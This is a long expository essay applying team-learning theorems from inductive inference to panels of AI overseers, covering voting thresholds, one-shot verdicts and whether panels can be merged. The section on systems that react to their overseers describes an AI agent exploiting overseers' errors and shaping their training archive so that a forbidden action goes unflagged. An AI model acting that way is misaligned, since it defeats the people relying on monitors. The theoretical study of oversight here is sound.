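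The cut-off is 5/6, even though alternating between two programs is easier than settling on one, because the team's members may alternate too and the single learner that replaces them is still limited to two programs. Jain and Sharma prove that 5/6 is exact by finding a class that a [5,6] team can learn and no single learner can. They describe the problem for limits of three or more programs as more difficult and give no cut-off.

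A bare majority can be enough for EX on positive data if every guess a member makes includes all the numbers seen so far, as with the learners Osherson and colleagues consider. If such a learner settles, its final guess contains the whole target, although it may be too large. When two of three members succeed, the director can stay with any pair that has settled and output the numbers that both programs list. At least one of the programs is correct and the other can only add numbers, so the numbers they share are exactly the target.

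Pitt's equivalence also fails on positive data. Ambainis reports that [2,4] teams and [1,2] teams differ in power, while [3,6] teams are equivalent to [1,2] teams, so the success ratio no longer determines what a team can learn. Jain and Sharma suggest that the lack of negative data is the cause. In support, they show that if the teacher also labels the numbers outside the language, team learning and probabilistic learning are again equivalent, as they are for functions.

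The rounding rule also appears in a model without negative data, from *Learning from Streams* by Jain, Stephan and Ye. Each member of a team sees only part of the data, and the members may pool what they have seen only finitely many times. If an algorithm can decide which numbers belong to each language in the class, the power of such a team depends only on n/m rounded down.

### Reach and dependability

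Suppose nine overseers learn from labelled verdicts, and for every standard the developers might have in mind, at least five of the nine end up with the right criterion. If we translate learners into overseers as before, we can infer from Pitt and Smith's rule that some single overseer could learn all of those standards too. This inference requires at least five overseers to succeed on every standard in the class. If the developers can rely on only four, a single overseer may not be able to learn them all.

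If the overseers see only an archive of approved actions, a single overseer can always replace the panel under EX only if more than two thirds of the panel must succeed, which means at least seven of the nine. Under BC, five are enough. BC seems the better model of what developers need, since it makes no difference to them if an overseer keeps rewording its rule while judging every case correctly. If BC is the better model, a panel that needs only a bare majority to succeed can learn nothing that a single overseer can't, in either setting.

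Voting can still be a reliable way to reach a verdict, since the majority is right in every case if most of the overseers hold the right criterion. But the theorems undercut the hope that a panel with this assurance can also learn more than a single overseer could. Among the three specialists who each assumed a different number of forbidden actions, only one is guaranteed to be right, and the other two can outvote it.

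Developers could fill a nine-member panel with nine specialists for nine kinds of standard, three for each of three kinds, or nine overseers that all aim to cover everything. The more members are right about each standard, the fewer standards the panel covers. In ordinary classification, specialists can cover no more than one learner can because, as Charikar and colleagues note, additional labelled data can show which of several hypotheses is the most accurate.

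The single learner in these theorems, however, need not be one of the existing members, and it may need more computation than any of them. Suppose there are three kinds of target, X, Y and Z. One learner can handle X and Y, another Y and Z, and a third X and Z. None of them can handle all three kinds, but on any given target, two of the three succeed. When the targets are functions, the director's procedure can therefore combine them into one learner that handles all three kinds. That learner has to run the other three and merge their outputs. Similarly, the "single overseer" that replaces a panel may be the whole panel plus a rule for combining its judgments.

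Osherson and colleagues suggest that building a team in which a majority always succeeds may be more feasible than designing one learner from scratch. If there is a general method for combining a team into one learner, it has to be found only once, and each new problem requires only building a team. Their procedure is such a method for functions.

Panels may also be more dependable than single overseers, but the theorems do not cover this. The learners in them make no mistakes once they have succeeded, whereas a real overseer with a sound criterion may still misread a case. A vote can correct such errors if the other members do not make the same ones.

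## Overseers that must give one final verdict

The learners in Pitt and Smith's rule may be wrong many times before they settle, but a monitor that approves a bank transfer can't take the approval back once the money has gone. The closest model is one-shot learning (FIN), where a learner's single guess is final. Here, each member of a panel of overseers studies examples for a while and then fixes its criterion for good. A member that never commits counts as having failed.

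Jain and Sharma report that when each learner must give one final guess, one learner can always replace the team only if more than two thirds of the members, rather than a bare majority, must succeed. They note that this also follows from Rūsiņš Freivalds's 1979 work on one-shot learners that flip coins.

### Waiting for enough guesses

Take an [m,n] team with a success ratio above 2/3. A single one-shot learner can replace it as follows:

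1. Pass the data to all n members and wait until m of them have guessed. This must happen, because at least m members succeed and nobody can succeed without guessing.
2. At most n − m members of the whole team fail, so at most n − m of these m guesses are wrong. At least m − (n − m) = 2m − n are right.
3. Output one program. On any input, it runs the m guessed programs side by side and returns the first value on which 2m − n of them agree.

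The correct programs return the right value at every input, so the right value always gets at least 2m − n votes. A wrong value gets at most n − m votes. The vote is therefore safe if 2m − n > n − m, or equivalently m/n > 2/3.

If three of four members must succeed, the learner waits for three guesses. At most one is wrong, so any value that two of the guessed programs return is correct. If only two of three must succeed, the learner waits for two guesses, one of which may be wrong. When they disagree, it can't tell which is right, and a third guess may never arrive.

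So voting is enough here, and the single learner doesn't have to switch between pairs as the laboratory director does. The same vote works on positive data, where a program lists numbers instead of returning values. Jain and Sharma show that the cut-off for one-shot learning is 2/3 there too.

The cut-off is higher than 1/2 because failed members may stay silent. If every member were certain to guess eventually, the learner could wait for all n guesses, and a bare majority of correct guesses would be enough. A deadline would force everyone to guess, but some members who would have been right later might then guess wrong, which would lower m, the number of members sure to succeed.

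### A majority that no single learner can replace

At exactly 2/3, the failure extends beyond this particular procedure. *The Strength of Noninclusions for Teams of Finite Learners (Extended Abstract)* (Kummer, 1994) used a family of classes that shows why. *Probabilistic and Team PFIN-type Learning* (Ambainis) gives the general definition. The simplest useful case is as follows.

The function's value at 0 is some number i, and its later values depend on whether program number i stops when run with i as its input. If the program never stops, all the later values are 0. If it stops after t steps, the next t values are 0, the one after that may be 0 or 1, and the rest are 0.

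A [2,3] team can learn this class. Two members guess immediately, one that the free value, if there is one, will be 0, and the other that it will be 1. The second member's guess is a program that runs program i to find out where the 1 belongs. The third member waits until program i stops, reads the free value and then guesses. If program i never stops, both early guesses are right. If it stops, the third member's guess and one of the early guesses are right.

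If a single one-shot learner could do the same, we could use it to find out, for every i, whether program i stops, which is the halting problem and cannot be solved by any algorithm. We show the learner i, followed by zeros, until it guesses. It must guess eventually, because i followed by endless zeros is a possible target for every i. If it guesses after s zeros, we run program i for s steps. If the program has not stopped by then, it never will. If it stopped later, the free value would still have been open when the learner guessed, and one guess cannot be right for both 0 and 1.

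The argument against majorities is weaker when guesses are final. If learners may revise their guesses about functions, one learner can learn any class that a majority of a team always learns. With final guesses, two of three members can succeed on every target in a class that no single learner can learn. But no algorithm can combine the members' guesses into one correct final guess for every target in that class, because the members and the algorithm together would be a single learner.

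### The steps between two thirds and one half

Freivalds found that more classes become learnable when the required success probability falls to 2/3, 3/5, 4/7, 5/9 and so on, or n/(2n − 1) in general, but not between these values. A one-shot learner that succeeds with probability 0.62 can learn exactly what a [2,3] team can, because 0.62 lies between 3/5 and 2/3. At 3/5, it can learn what a [3,5] team can.

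The free value explains these fractions. Suppose it can be 0, 1 or 2. In a team of five, three members guess at once, one for each possible value, and two wait. If program i never stops, all three early guesses are right. If it stops, one early guess and both late ones are right, so three of the five members succeed either way.

A [2,3] team can't do this. For some i, at least two members must commit before the free value appears, or the team would solve the halting problem. If exactly two commit early, they guess at most two of the three possible values, so when the free value is one they didn't guess, only the third member can be right. If all three commit early, they can guess all three values between them, but then only one member is right. With n possible values, n members can each commit early to a different value while n − 1 wait. One early guess is right, and so are all the members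 who wait, so the fraction of the team that is right is n/(2n − 1).

### Why two of four can do more than one of two

At a ratio of 1/2, the number of members starts to matter as well as the fraction. Ambainis calls it a surprising discovery that a [2,4] team can learn a class that no [1,2] team can. (For learners that may revise, this happens on positive data but not with functions.)

Kummer's construction again provides an example. The function now starts with the numbers of two programs. When either program stops, a free value of 0 or 1 appears among the zeros. I call each free value a fork because the function can continue in two ways.

 

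In the team of four, two members commit at the start and predict different values at the first fork. One of them is wrong there, so a third member guesses. The two guesses that still fit the data predict different values at the second fork. That fork eliminates one of them, and the last member guesses. Two members end up right no matter how many programs stop.

In a team of two, one member must commit before the first fork, which can prove it wrong, and the other must then commit before the second fork, which can prove it wrong too. The pair could avoid this only by always waiting long enough. We could then list, for any two programs, at most two candidate answers for which of them stop, with the true answer among them. Ambainis, following Kummer, uses the fact that such lists would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

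The same count shows how many members a team needs if a given number must be right at every stage and each fork goes as badly as it can:

| Must be right | Commit at the start | Added after fork 1 | Added after fork 2 | Members needed | Members in a team with ratio 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

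A [3,6] team is weaker than a [2,4] team, although it has more members and the same ratio. Only an even number of guesses can split equally at a fork, and when the split is unequal, the data can always match the smaller group. According to Ambainis, the [1,2], [3,6] and [5,10] teams are equivalent, and so are the [2,4], [4,8] and [6,12] teams. A coin-flipping learner that succeeds with probability 1/2 is as powerful as the second, stronger set of teams.

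### Below one half

The next step below 1/2 is at 24/49, followed by 20/41, 18/37 and 17/35. Researchers proved each of these separately and at first saw no formula for them. In 1997 Robert Daley and Bala Kalyanasundaram found that (12m − 16)/(25m − 34) gives the steps between 12/25 and 1/2, with a few exceptions. Their full proof for this range of probabilities, which is only 0.02 wide, is more than 100 pages long.

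Much of the difficulty comes from guesses that run forever on some inputs. Popperian learners avoid it because every guess they make, even a wrong one, must be a total program, one that returns a value at every input. Above 1/2, their steps are the same as Freivalds's. They have no steps between 12/25 and 1/2, where the long proof showed that unrestricted learners have infinitely many.

Ambainis proves that one rule generates all the steps for Popperian learners. The number 1 is a step, and if p₁, …, pₛ are steps, then so is

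p = s / (s − 1 + 1/p₁ + … + 1/pₛ),

provided that none of p₁, …, pₛ is greater than p/(1 − p). The rule describes a fork with s branches, each of which may lead to more forks. Two branches without further forks give 2/(1 + 1 + 1) = 2/3. If each branch leads to another two-way fork, the result is 2/(1 + 3/2 + 3/2) = 1/2, as for the team of four. If one branch leads to a two-way fork and the other to a three-way fork, it is 2/(1 + 3/2 + 5/3) = 12/25.

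Ambainis uses this rule to derive an algorithm that decides whether Popperian learners can learn the same classes at any two given success probabilities. But the steps, listed from the highest down, are ordered like epsilon-zero, an infinite ordinal reached by nesting sequences inside sequences to ever greater depth. The steps from 1 down to 1/2 form a single infinite sequence. By 2/5 there are infinitely many such sequences, one after another, and the nesting deepens at lower probabilities. Ambainis concludes that a more explicit description of the whole list is unlikely.

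Team size can matter even more at a ratio of 2/5 than at 1/2. *Use of Reduction Arguments in Determining Popperian FIN-Type Learning Capabilities* (Daley and Kalyanasundaram, 1993) shows that quadrupling a team at 2/5 increases its power, so a [2,5] team is weaker than an [8,20] team, which is weaker than a [32,80] team. As Ambainis states the theorem, it covers teams whose size is not a multiple of 15. He also proves that for every ratio, some team size is at least as powerful as all others. At 2/5, the best size must be a multiple of 15, since quadrupling would otherwise improve it.

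Published accounts differ on whether an algorithm can compare any two teams of unrestricted one-shot learners. Ambainis, Apsitis and colleagues (2001) announce that one can in *Hierarchies of probabilistic and team FIN-learning*. But Ambainis, citing that work, credits it with the weaker result that an algorithm can list the steps, and calls the decision problem open.

### What a solution to the halting problem would change

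The forks above put a single learner at a disadvantage because it does not know whether a program will stop. With an oracle for the halting problem, it could find out, then guess at once if program i never stops or wait for the free value if it does. This closes the gap between one learner and the [2,3] team for this class.

According to Ambainis, Kummer proved that a team with a halting oracle can learn everything an [m,n] team can learn without one, unless some fraction 1/k is at least m/n but less than the first team's ratio. In that case, no oracle of any kind is enough. The only thresholds that remain with oracles are therefore 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the same ones Pitt found for learners that may revise.

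For teams with a ratio above 1/2, a single learner can use the oracle to adapt the laboratory director's method. The learner waits for m guesses that never contradict one another at any input, which the oracle can check. Because m is more than half of n, at least one of these guesses is correct, so the learner can output a program that returns the first value any of them produces. The director needed to change her mind because she might discover contradictions late, but the oracle reveals them before the learner gives its answer.

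Balbach's example shows why the step at 1/2 remains. The class contains the zero function and every function with a single 1, and two one-shot learners can divide it between them. If more than half of a team must succeed, then more than half must eventually commit to the zero function while seeing only zeros. If a 1 then appears, fewer than half of the members can still respond. An oracle doesn't help, because no program determines whether the 1 will come.

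An oracle weaker than a halting oracle can close some gaps. To match a [24,49] team, a [1,2] team needs only an oracle that correctly reports a program's output whenever that output is 0 or 1. In other cases, including when the program runs forever, the oracle may answer anything. For Popperian learners, however, any gap that an oracle can close requires a halting oracle.

### Final verdicts in a panel

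AI overseers can face a similar fork over a regulatory question. Suppose a regulator might rule on a certain kind of transaction, and could either permit or forbid it. Whichever way a ruling goes, one overseer's fixed criterion permits such transactions afterward and another's forbids them. A third overseer waits for the ruling before fixing its criterion. If the first two otherwise agree with the true standard, and the third can learn that standard from the ruling, two of the three will be right whatever happens. A single overseer that had to commit without knowing whether a ruling was coming could be wrong.

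Better forecasting would help with part of this problem. If an overseer knew whether the regulator would rule, it could decide whether to commit immediately or wait, without predicting the content of the ruling. This is an analogy with Kummer's theorem, since regulators are not computer programs, but it distinguishes a weakness that greater capability might remove from one that only later information can remove. The theorems also ignore the harm that waiting can do when someone needs a verdict on a transaction today.

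The most plausible lesson for AI overseers is that requiring a final verdict raises the majority at which one overseer can replace a panel. If nine overseers learn from labelled verdicts and may revise their criteria, one overseer can replace them when at least five must succeed. If each may commit to criteria only once and some may never commit, one overseer can replace them only when at least seven must succeed. When the requirement is six, the panel may cover standards that no single overseer can. A developer who freezes the overseers' criteria before deployment therefore has more theoretical reason to keep several overseers than a developer who keeps updating the criteria.

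The results at 1/2 also suggest that the fraction of members expected to be right may not be enough to describe a panel. Two of four and three of six are the same fraction, but four members can divide up the open possibilities differently than six can. This does not make four a better panel size than six in practice, because the advantage of four depends on members deliberately hedging against different possibilities.

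The exact fractions have no such practical reading. They come from classes of targets built around programs that nobody can predict will stop or run forever, and a developer's possible standards may not depend on such programs. The theorems also assume that at least m members succeed on every target, whereas tests of real overseers measure how often they are right on a sample of cases. A panel would need at least 49 members to have a success ratio of exactly 24/49, and no sample could establish that 24 of them would be right about every possible standard.

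## The view that the theorems hardly apply to AI panels

The learners in these theorems must eventually get a whole standard exactly right, at some unknown date. An AI overseer judges one case at a time, often by a deadline, and can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. A sceptic could conclude that the theorems hardly apply to AI overseers. The definitions suggest this criticism, but nobody appears to have published it.

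### Whole criteria and single cases

A learner succeeds or fails on a whole target, whereas people who test model judges count the cases each judge gets right. The two ways of counting can disagree completely, even if a standard covers only three cases:

| Overseer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First panel:** A | wrong | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | right |
| C | right | right | wrong |
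| Majority of A, B, C | right | right | right |
| **Second panel:** D | right | right | right |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| F | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Majority of D, E, F | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Nobody on the first panel holds the right criterion, so as a team of learners it has no successful members, yet its majority is right every time. The second panel is a successful [1,3] team because of D, but its majority is always wrong. Jury theorems such as Condorcet's avoid this mismatch because they start from a given choice problem and a voting procedure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains.

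The theorem that a reliable majority can learn nothing beyond the reach of one learner applies to the first panel. Suppose that, from some point on, most of a panel's current criteria are right about each possible case. Then a program that consults all of them and returns the majority verdict is a right criterion, and a learner that always outputs this program succeeds under BC. This single learner, which is again the panel with its vote, can therefore handle every standard that the voting panel can, even if no member can handle any of them alone.

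The second panel is a more serious problem for the view that panels cover more than single overseers do. D's success is useful only if someone acts on D's verdicts rather than on the vote.

A language model has a criterion if it gives a definite verdict on every possible input. A model with fixed weights, fixed instructions and no randomness in its output does this. A model that samples its answers may pass an output on one run and fail it on the next, so it has only a probability of each verdict. The theorems about learners that flip coins do not cover such a model, because in those theorems the randomness affects which program the learner guesses, and the program itself always gives the same answers.

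### No date and no signal

A learner that succeeds in the limit still succeeds if we replace its first million guesses with nonsense. The theorems about learning in the limit therefore imply nothing about how an overseer will perform on its first million examples. The same is true of the negative results, since a learner that must fail on some target may still be right for a very long time.

The learner cannot detect when its answer has become correct, and Zeugmann and Zilles note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a learner has converged. A one-shot learner does signal when it has reached its answer, but it can learn fewer classes and still has no time limit.

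Charikar and colleagues provide a partial reply. They draw the examples independently from one fixed distribution instead of letting a hostile teacher choose them. The distribution gives positive probability to every member of the target and to nothing else. They then study the probability that a list of k guesses lacks the target after t examples.

If some learner can identify a class in the limit with k guesses, then some learner's probability of error on that class falls at least exponentially as t grows. Otherwise, for every learner there is a target and a distribution for which the probability of error keeps returning to roughly 1/(k+1) or more.

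A learner can identify a set that contains either every integer or all but one by making two guesses, "all integers" and "all except the first number not yet seen". If 5 is missing and the learner's order is 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, its second guess is right once the ten numbers before 5 have appeared. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of draws, but it can fall very slowly. If each of the ten numbers has a probability of at least 1/100 per draw, the chance that any is still unseen after 1,000 draws is below 0.05%. If one of them has a probability of only one in a million, there is a 37% chance that it is still unseen after a million draws.

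The theorem guarantees the shape of this curve, but its constants depend on the target and the distribution. Developers with 50,000 approved actions cannot use the theorem to find out whether that is enough, because the answer depends on the standard the overseers are trying to learn. They also cannot tell from a low probability of error which of the k guesses is right.

The negative half of the theorem shows that trouble in the limit also appears in finite random samples. Charikar and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

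1. Suppose that, for every target and distribution, a learner's error eventually stays clearly below 1/(k+1). Split the examples into many batches, run the learner on each batch, and keep the k languages that appear in the most lists. As the number and size of the batches grow, this improved learner becomes permanently right with probability 1.
2. Now take any listing of the target, however hostile. A learner with coins can draw random examples from it, choosing the first item with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4 and so on, and pass them to the improved learner.
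3. Remove the coins by considering all possible sequences of flips and again keeping the k most frequent languages. Eventually the target is in more than k/(k+1) of the lists. If it were not among the k most frequent, k other languages would be at least as frequent, and the lists would need more than k entries on average.
4. The result is an ordinary learner that identifies the class in the limit with k guesses, which contradicts the assumption that no learner can.

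With k = 1, step 3 is the majority vote that gives BC its cut-off of 1/2.

On random data, a panel has an advantage on such standards only if nobody knows the distribution well enough to tell whether an unseen action is forbidden or merely rare. If developers knew, for every action, a minimum frequency with which it would appear if permitted, a single overseer could treat an action as forbidden once it had been absent for long enough, waiting longer for rarer actions. With a suitable waiting rule, the overseer would settle on the right criterion with probability 1, even if any finite number of actions could be forbidden.

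### Artificial classes and natural ones

Many of the proofs use classes that rarely come up elsewhere, such as the self-describing functions. Zeugmann and Zilles concede that such classes may seem artificial because they rely on "coding tricks". If team learning needed these tricks, it would have little to do with oversight.

Following a conjecture by Bārzdiņš, researchers examined what happens without the tricks. Fulk called a class of functions robustly learnable if it stays learnable under every algorithmic transformation that turns complete functions into complete functions. The self-describing functions fail this test because deleting the first value of each one produces all the computable functions, which no finite team can learn.

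But Zeugmann and Zilles report that Jain, Smith and Wiehagen proved that larger teams still have an advantage on robustly learnable classes, under both EX and BC. For every n, there is a class that some team of n+1 can learn under every such recoding but no team of n can learn.

With positive data, the examples need no tricks. Suppose an AI agent may buy things either without limit or up to some limit in whole dollars, and the overseers see only approved purchases. If every permitted amount eventually appears, this is the earlier class containing the set of all positive integers and the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, which two overseers can cover but one cannot. A missing integer is like a recipient absent from a bank's record of approved payments, who may be banned or may never have been paid.

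A sceptic can still object that these classes are infinite, while real inputs have a maximum length, so strictly speaking only finitely many standards are possible. One learner can learn any finite class, as Zeugmann and Zilles note for functions. The same is true with positive data, because one can build a tell-tale for each language by picking from it, for each smaller language in the class, a number that the smaller language lacks.

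That single learner may be no use in practice, though. There are about 10^143 possible messages of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suppose that at most one is forbidden. A single overseer can wait until every other message has appeared before it concludes that one is forbidden, but that will never happen. If it concludes this sooner, it risks being wrong when every message is permitted but one turns up late. Two overseers can avoid this choice if one assumes that every message is permitted and the other assumes that one is forbidden. The infinite class models their situation better than the finite one, because no overseer will ever see close to all the possible messages.

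### Systems that react to their overseers

The hostile teacher can show the examples in any order, but she must eventually show every member of the target and nothing else. An AI agent does not have to follow these rules. It may choose actions that exploit its overseers' mistakes, and may avoid some permitted actions altogether.

The theorems' strict definition of success is an advantage against a hostile agent, because an overseer with the right criterion judges every action correctly, including one chosen to fool it. A judge that is right on 99% of a test sample doesn't offer this protection, since an agent that discovers the other 1% can keep exploiting it. But until an overseer settles on the right criterion, each wrong one it adopts gives the agent an opportunity, and success in the limit puts no bound on the number of wrong criteria.

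The agent can also influence what the overseers learn if the archive is a record of its own approved behaviour. Suppose action 5 is forbidden and action 3 is harmless, but the agent never performs action 3. The overseer that flags the first unseen action will settle on flagging action 3, while its partner passes everything. Neither will ever flag action 5, so the team fails on this archive even though it covers both kinds of standard on complete data.

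The theorems about learning in the limit still hold if the agent eventually performs every permitted action, since they allow the actions to come in any order. The exponential rates rely on a stronger assumption, that actions are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and an agent that reacts to its overseers will generally violate it.

### Criteria that are nearly right

Researchers have studied what happens if a learner's final guess may be wrong on a fixed number of inputs, or on any finite number. This work addresses the objection that the theorems require an exactly correct guess, while real overseers need not be perfect.

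For functions, the main results still hold. Jain and Sharma report that the EX cut-off stays at 1/2 for any such allowance, provided it is the same for the team members and the single learner. A [1,2] team can also still learn more than one learner can. If a learner's final program has finitely many errors, another learner can correct each guess at the inputs it has already seen. Once it has seen the last input on which the final program is wrong, it will output only correct programs, so it succeeds under BC. But no BC learner can learn the union of the two classes in the non-union theorem, so no learner that is allowed finitely many errors can learn it either.

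With positive data, tolerance for errors can make the problem of missing integers trivial. If at most one integer is missing, a learner that always guesses "all integers" is wrong about at most one number. If any finite number may be missing, no finite team can learn the class exactly, but the same guess still has only finitely many errors. Tabe and Zeugmann's *Two Variations of Inductive Inference of Languages from Positive Data* (1995) uses families of this kind to compare tolerance with team size.

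They prove that *a*+1 members can match, without any errors, a single learner that is allowed *a* errors. They first adjust the single learner so that its final guess contains the whole target and its only errors are extra numbers. Each member then assumes a different number of extras, from none to *a*, like the specialists for missing integers. Tabe and Zeugmann show that *a* members are not always enough. Conversely, a team of two can learn some classes that no single learner allowed *a* errors can learn. One such class contains the full set of numbers and every set missing exactly *a*+1 of them.

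Counting errors this way is misleading for oversight. An overseer that passes everything is "nearly right" when few actions are forbidden, but its errors are the forbidden actions it was supposed to catch. The theorems treat all errors alike, whereas developers can tolerate a few errors if the cases are harmless or rare.

Allowing a single overseer any finite number of errors does not always remove the need for a team. An example is the agent that may or may not have a spending limit. A hostile teacher repeatedly shows a one-dollar purchase until the overseer guesses a criterion that permits only finitely many amounts. The overseer must eventually do so, because the limit may really be one dollar. The teacher then does the same with two dollars, three dollars and so on. She eventually shows every amount, so there is no limit, but infinitely often the overseer's criterion has been wrong about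 infinitely many amounts. The team of two is exactly right in either case.

Jain and Sharma prove a similar result for a majority. In their class, each language contains three columns of numbers, and the largest number in at least two of them encodes a program that lists the whole language. Three learners can each follow one column, and at least two will be right. No single learner can identify every language in the class from positive data, even if it is allowed finitely many errors.

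Some overseers may be unable to express the true standard. Suppose a learner can guess only sets that lack exactly one integer, while the target may also be the full set. Each target is then within one error of some available guess. But if the target is the full set, the learner must settle on some guess, say "all except 7", after finitely many examples. If those examples did not include 5, the target might instead be "all except 5", and the same guess would be wrong about both 5 and 7. Tabe and Zeugmann prove that restricting the guesses at most doubles the error bound. If a class is learnable with a errors and each target is within a errors of an available guess, a learner restricted to those guesses needs at most 2a errors.

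### The claims that survive

These objections apply most strongly to the numerical thresholds. The thresholds that Jain and Sharma collect for positive data range from 1/2 to 5/6, depending on how a learner may alternate between correct programs. Allowing errors complicates them further. If three of four members must succeed and each may make one error, the vote that replaces them can make two, because the member that fails can side with a different successful member each time. Developers cannot tell which of these definitions fits a trained model, so they should not base the size of a majority on any of the fractions.

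The claim that some panels cannot be merged is more robust. As with final guesses, a rule that always merged the members' guesses correctly would turn the panel into a single successful learner. The rule therefore cannot exist when there is no such learner, whatever the panel's size or success ratio. This argument only requires that success be defined the same way for the members and the merged learner.

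The claim that a single overseer cannot always settle on the right criterion is also robust for standards like the spending limit. It still holds when the data are random or contain finitely many errors, and it doesn't rely on self-describing programs. But it does depend on the overseer seeing only approved examples. Tabe and Zeugmann note that one learner can identify a whole listed family of languages exactly if labelled examples are available and one algorithm can decide membership in every language of the family.

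## Whether anyone can tell which member is right

A team can succeed without anyone knowing which member succeeded. This is a serious problem for the view that panels cover more than single overseers, because developers have to choose which verdict to act on.

### A panel with a rule is one learner

One program can run all the members of a panel and then apply an algorithm that merges their guesses, so the panel and the algorithm together are a single learner. If no single learner can learn some class of standards, then no merging algorithm can succeed on the whole class, whether it uses a vote, a weighted average or another model that reads the members' guesses and decides.

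This argument covers every rule that anyone could program, but it assumes that the rule has no information about the target beyond the data the members receive. It does not apply to a rule that can also use the result of an experiment or ask a person who knows the answer.

By the same reasoning, panels are also subject to proofs that no algorithm can check AI agents perfectly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden operation. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until the operation occurs, but no algorithm can approve all the safe programs and no others. For any algorithm that approves only safe programs, one can write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's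 own code and performs the forbidden operation if the algorithm approves. The algorithm therefore can't approve this program. As a result, the program never performs the forbidden operation, so it is a safe program that the algorithm fails to approve.

Pérez-Acle does not discuss panels, but the checker in this argument could be nine overseers and a voting rule. The troublesome program would run all nine and count the votes. Randomising the checker doesn't help either, because a deterministic checker can replace any randomised one that, for each program, is right with probability at least 2/3.

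These are worst-case results. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status the simulation could settle, running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. A panel can also do better than its members in this setting if each approval comes with a proof that a machine can check. The gatekeeper then admits any program for which at least one member supplies a valid proof, even if the others supply none, because checking the proof is enough to tell that this member is right. Some safe programs will still have no proof from any member.

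### Four levels of access

Osherson and colleagues ask how much their laboratory director gains from knowing more about her scientists. They compare four levels of access:

1. She has the scientists' own programs, as well as the data.
2. She can use the scientists as black boxes, feeding them any data she likes and seeing what they guess, but she cannot read their programs. She also sees the real data.
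3. She sees the real data and the guesses the scientists have made so far.
4. She sees only the guesses.

For functions, the lowest level is enough to replace a successful majority, because the pair-by-pair procedure uses only the guesses. With positive data, even the highest level is not always enough, as Osherson and colleagues prove with a team of three in which two members are right about each target.

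Each target in the example is a set containing numbers tagged "A", numbers tagged "B", and counters. Let a be the smallest number tagged "A" and b the smallest tagged "B". Program a lists the target if the number of counters is odd, program b lists it if the number is even, and both list it if there are infinitely many counters.

Member A always guesses program a, using the smallest "A" number seen so far, and member B does the same with program b. Member C guesses program a when the number of counters seen so far is odd and program b when it is even.

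| Counters in the target | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd number | right | may be wrong | right |
| An even number | may be wrong | right | right |
| Infinitely many | right | right | may switch forever |

No single learner can learn this class, even if its final guess may have finitely many errors. For learners that must be exactly right, one can prove this by writing two programs, numbered a and b, that simulate the supposed learner. The recursion theorem allows each program to use both numbers. The data begin with a tagged "A", b tagged "B" and one counter, and continue as follows:

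1. The number of counters is now odd. Let program a list exactly the items shown so far, and let program b list those items plus one new counter. Both sets are possible targets.
2. Simulate the learner on two continuations of the data. One only repeats the items already shown. The other adds the new counter and then repeats everything. The learner cannot keep its current guess forever on both, because the two sets differ. So it must change its guess on at least one of them.
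3. When the simulation finds such a change, extend the real data along that continuation, and add the new counter if it is not there yet. Let both programs list everything shown so far.
4. The number of counters is now even. Repeat the steps with a and b exchanged.

Every round ends, because otherwise the learner would fail on one of that round's two possible targets. So the data contain infinitely many counters, and both programs list exactly what the data contain. This set belongs to the class, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

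No single learner can learn this class, so a director cannot combine A, B and C into one that does, even if she fully understands all three programs. She never knows whether the counters have stopped. If they have, she should follow C, but if they go on forever, following C may mean switching forever.

The failure depends on her having to settle on one program. Under BC, the vote described earlier, among the latest guesses, is eventually right in every row of the table. But the two-member team that learns the integers with at most one missing, in which only one member is right, cannot be merged even under BC.

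### Hints inside the members

Osherson and colleagues show that combining can fail even when a single learner could handle all the team's targets. Given any two programs a and b, a team can have a member A that always guesses a, a member B that always guesses b, and a member C that chooses between them by counting, as before. Such a team succeeds on at most two targets, which a single learner can always handle.

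Each of these teams has a rule that works for it. If a and b list the same set, the director should adopt A's guess and keep it. If they list different sets, she should follow C, who must be one of the two successful members. But no single rule works for all these teams, even if the director has the members' programs. If one did, a learner could read a and b from the data in the previous example, construct the matching team, apply the rule and learn the whole class, which no single learner can do.

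The director needs to know whether a and b list the same set, which no algorithm can determine in general. Osherson and colleagues use this to compare the levels of access by putting the missing information where only some directors can find it.

Every program has infinitely many others that behave identically, so one can choose versions of A and B in which A's program number is smaller than B's exactly when a and b list different sets. A director who reads the programs can compare the two numbers to know whom to follow, but one who can only experiment with the members cannot, because a program's number does not affect its behaviour.

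For the next comparison, the hint lies in how a member responds to one special sequence of data. A director who can experiment can show the member that sequence, while one who sees only its guesses on the real data may never see the response. Having the members' programs is therefore strictly better than having the members as black boxes, which is strictly better than seeing only the data and the guesses. Osherson and colleagues could not determine whether a director who sees the guesses gains anything by also seeing the data. To show that memory helps, they put the hint in a member's first guess, where a director who sees only the data and the latest guesses cannot use it.

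We can infer that developers may be able to combine overseers whose ordinary verdicts are not enough by inspecting their internal workings or testing them on invented cases. For example, an inspection might reveal that one overseer ignores a clause of the policy that no case has yet involved. But the proofs show only that such access can help, not that it usually will, because someone who knew the answer put the hint in their examples.

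### Choosing a member and merging members

Panels often include a model that picks the best of several judgments. When the task is to learn functions, picking a judgment is harder than merging them, because the director cannot always succeed by adopting one of the scientists' current guesses.

In the example that Osherson and colleagues use to prove this, the function's first two values are the numbers of two programs, p and q. One scientist guesses p, another guesses q (in a slightly different wording), and a third guesses that all values not yet seen are zero. The director follows an algorithm, so p and q can simulate her and respond to each of her choices:

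- If she adopts the guess of zeros, the next value is 1, and both programs return it.
- If she adopts p, the next value is 0, and for now only q returns it.
- If she adopts q, the next value is 0, and for now only p returns it.

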